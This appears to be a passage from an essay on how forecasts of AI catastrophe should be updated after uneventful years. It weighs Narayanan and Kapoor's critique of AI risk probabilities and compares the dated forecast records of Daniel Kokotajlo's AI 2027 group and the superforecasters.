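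Another reader asked how many doses the patient would have to survive before the doctor admitted that the drug was harmless. A third answered with an example like the letter in the desk in the first section. Someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days, with each day equally likely, should think after 990 days without it that it is about as likely as not to happen in the last ten. She can say when to give up her prediction only if she has spread her probability over time beforehand. A reader pointed out that this is harder for AI, because it is unclear whether the danger should grow with the years, with the computing power that companies use or with the amount of training data.

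### What ten quiet years are worth

If one camp gives disaster within ten years a 90% chance and another gives it 2%, ten quiet years had a 10% chance on the first view and a 98% chance on the second. The evidence favours the second camp by

0.98 / 0.10 = 9.8 to 1

Someone who began undecided should now be 91% confident in the second camp, and even someone who began 80% confident in the first should now be 29% confident in it.

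Many people concerned about AI give much lower figures. Mueller attacks the claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade, and complains that if humanity survived, the claim's supporters could say they had been "90 percent right". But survival would slightly favor a forecast of 2% over theirs. The ratio would be 0.98/0.90, or 1.09 to 1, which would raise an undecided person's confidence in the 2% forecast from 50% to 52%. It would take about 27 such decades to reach 9.8 to 1.

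The timing of the risk matters as much as its size. Someone who gives catastrophe a 20% chance by 2100, but only a 1% chance in the next five years, should after five quiet years believe

(20% − 1%) / (100% − 1%) = 19.2%

She can foresee this fall, but that doesn't mean she should lower her figure now, because the 1% chance that it jumps to 100% balances the likely drop. A commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* likewise argued that someone who expects a 1% risk every year until 2050 should expect to become slightly less worried with each quiet year.

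Other people could share her 20% and have far more to lose.

| Chance by 2100 | Part of it in the next five years | Belief after five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 19.2% |
| 20% | 5% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 15% | 5.9% |

Some prominent people who worry about AI risk have recently moved towards the lower rows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. If Christiano thinks much of the total risk falls in the next few years, reaching 2030 safely should change his mind a good deal.

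How much a quiet period should change minds also depends on why it was quiet. If nobody builds superhuman AI, the absence of catastrophe is no evidence about whether such a system would be safe. Suppose instead that someone builds one and no catastrophe follows, after the concerned had put the chance of catastrophe at 40% and the sceptics at 2%. That outcome favours the sceptics by 0.98/0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. Someone who had thought the two camps equally likely to be right should now give the sceptics a 62% chance, a much larger shift than a quiet year in which AI stood still would justify.

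### Forecasts that ordinary events can't refute

These calculations explain why critics are dissatisfied. Someone worried about AI can reason correctly through many uneventful years and barely change their view. One of Alexander's readers compared claims about the danger of human-level AI to the biblical day and hour that no man knows. The Edgy Optimist cites an old saying that anyone who predicts the end of the world should not give a date.

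The sceptics' view is just as hard to test. Someone who gives extinction by 2100 a 0.4% chance will also look right in every year that passes without it, and would look right for a long time even if the true risk were 20%. Many real dangers, including house fires, are unlikely in any one year, but insurers can check their estimates of fire risk because thousands of houses burn down.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) base their argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* on that difference. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count how often similar events have happened, which requires a reference class. People have proposed extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people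 will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to reason from a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones. No such theory exists for AI. The third is to offer a judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a feeling "dressed up" as a number.

A good track record would not make the third method reliable, they argue, because the scores used to judge forecasters barely penalise exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other would score better. They add that people who believe AI could change the world are more likely to work on it, so averaging their opinions may not remove the bias.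 They conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of such numbers.

Evidence since 2024 has supported their argument about track records, because forecasters' short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to their views about long-term risk. Nobody has produced a reference class for extinction by AI either. But forecasters now publish probabilities for nearer events, including AI disasters that kill at least 50 people, and people will be able to score those forecasts long before 2100.

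Two difficulties remain for Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Governments have to choose some policy while the risk is uncertain, and a policy that ignores the risk relies on a low estimate that nobody can justify by their three methods. Their argument also undermines the argument from failed alarms. If AI is too unlike past events for extinct animals or the industrial revolution to serve as a reference class, it is surely too unlike famines and oil shortages. A critic can't consistently say both that estimates of AI risk have no basis and that the record of failed alarms supports a low estimate.

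### Five questions for any camp

Where the argument from past alarms fails, a reader can still examine each forecaster's own record. Five questions help, whichever side the forecaster is on:

1. What did they predict, and for when?
2. What did they say would change their mind?
3. Have their definitions moved?
4. Who has left or joined?
5. Who gains from the position?

### A concerned forecaster: Daniel Kokotajlo

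On the concerned side, Kokotajlo has the best record of dated forecasts. In 2021 he predicted how AI would develop over the next five years, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got nearly all of it right. He expected American limits on chip exports and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy to arrive later than they did, and he forecast a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

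In April 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Their later forecasts use two milestones. The first, full automation of coding, is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

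| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Coding automated, then superintelligence | 2027 (scenario) |
| February 2026 | Coding automated | 2029 |
| April 2026 | Coding automated | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later and then earlier, unlike Campbell's or Chang's. The Guardian reported in a January 2026 headline that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said that such reports contained substantial errors. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reviewed their group's predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's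 pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. They had expected AI to score 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast.

On the second question, Kokotajlo named in advance the measure he considered most informative, METR's estimate of the longest coding task that AI can complete. He moved his date when that estimate rose faster than he had expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by then. These measures are evidence about how soon powerful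 AI will arrive, but they can't show whether it will be dangerous.

His definitions are explicit, but he has changed some of his assumptions. In April he cut the length of task that AI must handle before it could replace a company's coders from three years of human work to one, because he was impressed by the model Claude Opus 4.6, a judgement few outsiders can check. The group had also published one graph with a mistaken curve. AI's coding ability is on schedule when measured against the curve the group meant to draw, but has advanced at 66% of the forecast pace when measured against the published one. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave both figures, so readers can use the less flattering one.

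Turnover among the signatories can't explain the changed dates, because Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland signed all three 2026 updates that changed them. Others have moved towards their view, and Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Critics of AI risk warnings focus most on who gains from them. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, argues that apocalyptic ideas help the industry raise capital. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, thinks people who warned that AGI was near sped up the development they wanted to slow. Recht calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts" because they draw on the plans of companies that have trillions of dollars to carry them out. If he is right, those plans and that money are a reason to expect the forecasts of AI's abilities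 to come true. Kokotajlo's group gains attention by predicting early dates, but it also calls for an industry-wide pause, which AI investors presumably do not want.

### A sceptical forecaster: the superforecasters

On the sceptical side, the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters have the fullest dated record. Their 2022 forecast of AI's performance at the mathematical Olympiad was badly wrong, and they have since moved their expected date for AGI much earlier. Nothing has yet tested their estimate of a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

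Forecasters of AI risk have given a better account of what would change their minds than almost anyone in the older disputes. In the 2023 study, the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, said beforehand which finding by METR would raise their risk estimate about tenfold. The institute that ran the studies changed the definition of AGI between them, which may explain part of the shift in the forecasters' dates.

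Turnover can't explain the superforecasters' shift between 2025 and 2026, because the institute compared the same people, but the most dismissive superforecasters may never have joined its studies. Superforecasters also have reputations to protect. They earned them on short-range questions, where the safest guess is usually that little will change, and the habit of guessing that way made their AI forecasts less accurate.

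The next comparison between the two is due soon. Kokotajlo and his colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The superforecasters, whose median date for a similar milestone was 2047 when the institute asked in spring 2026, presumably gave it far less. Suppose they gave it 5% and Kokotajlo 50%. An observer who started out undecided between them should become 91% confident in Kokotajlo's view of AI progress if such AI arrives in time, and 66% confident in the superforecasters' view if it doesn't. The AI Futures Project assumed in its forecast that nobody would deliberately slow AI development by much, so a pause would leave the forecast untested.
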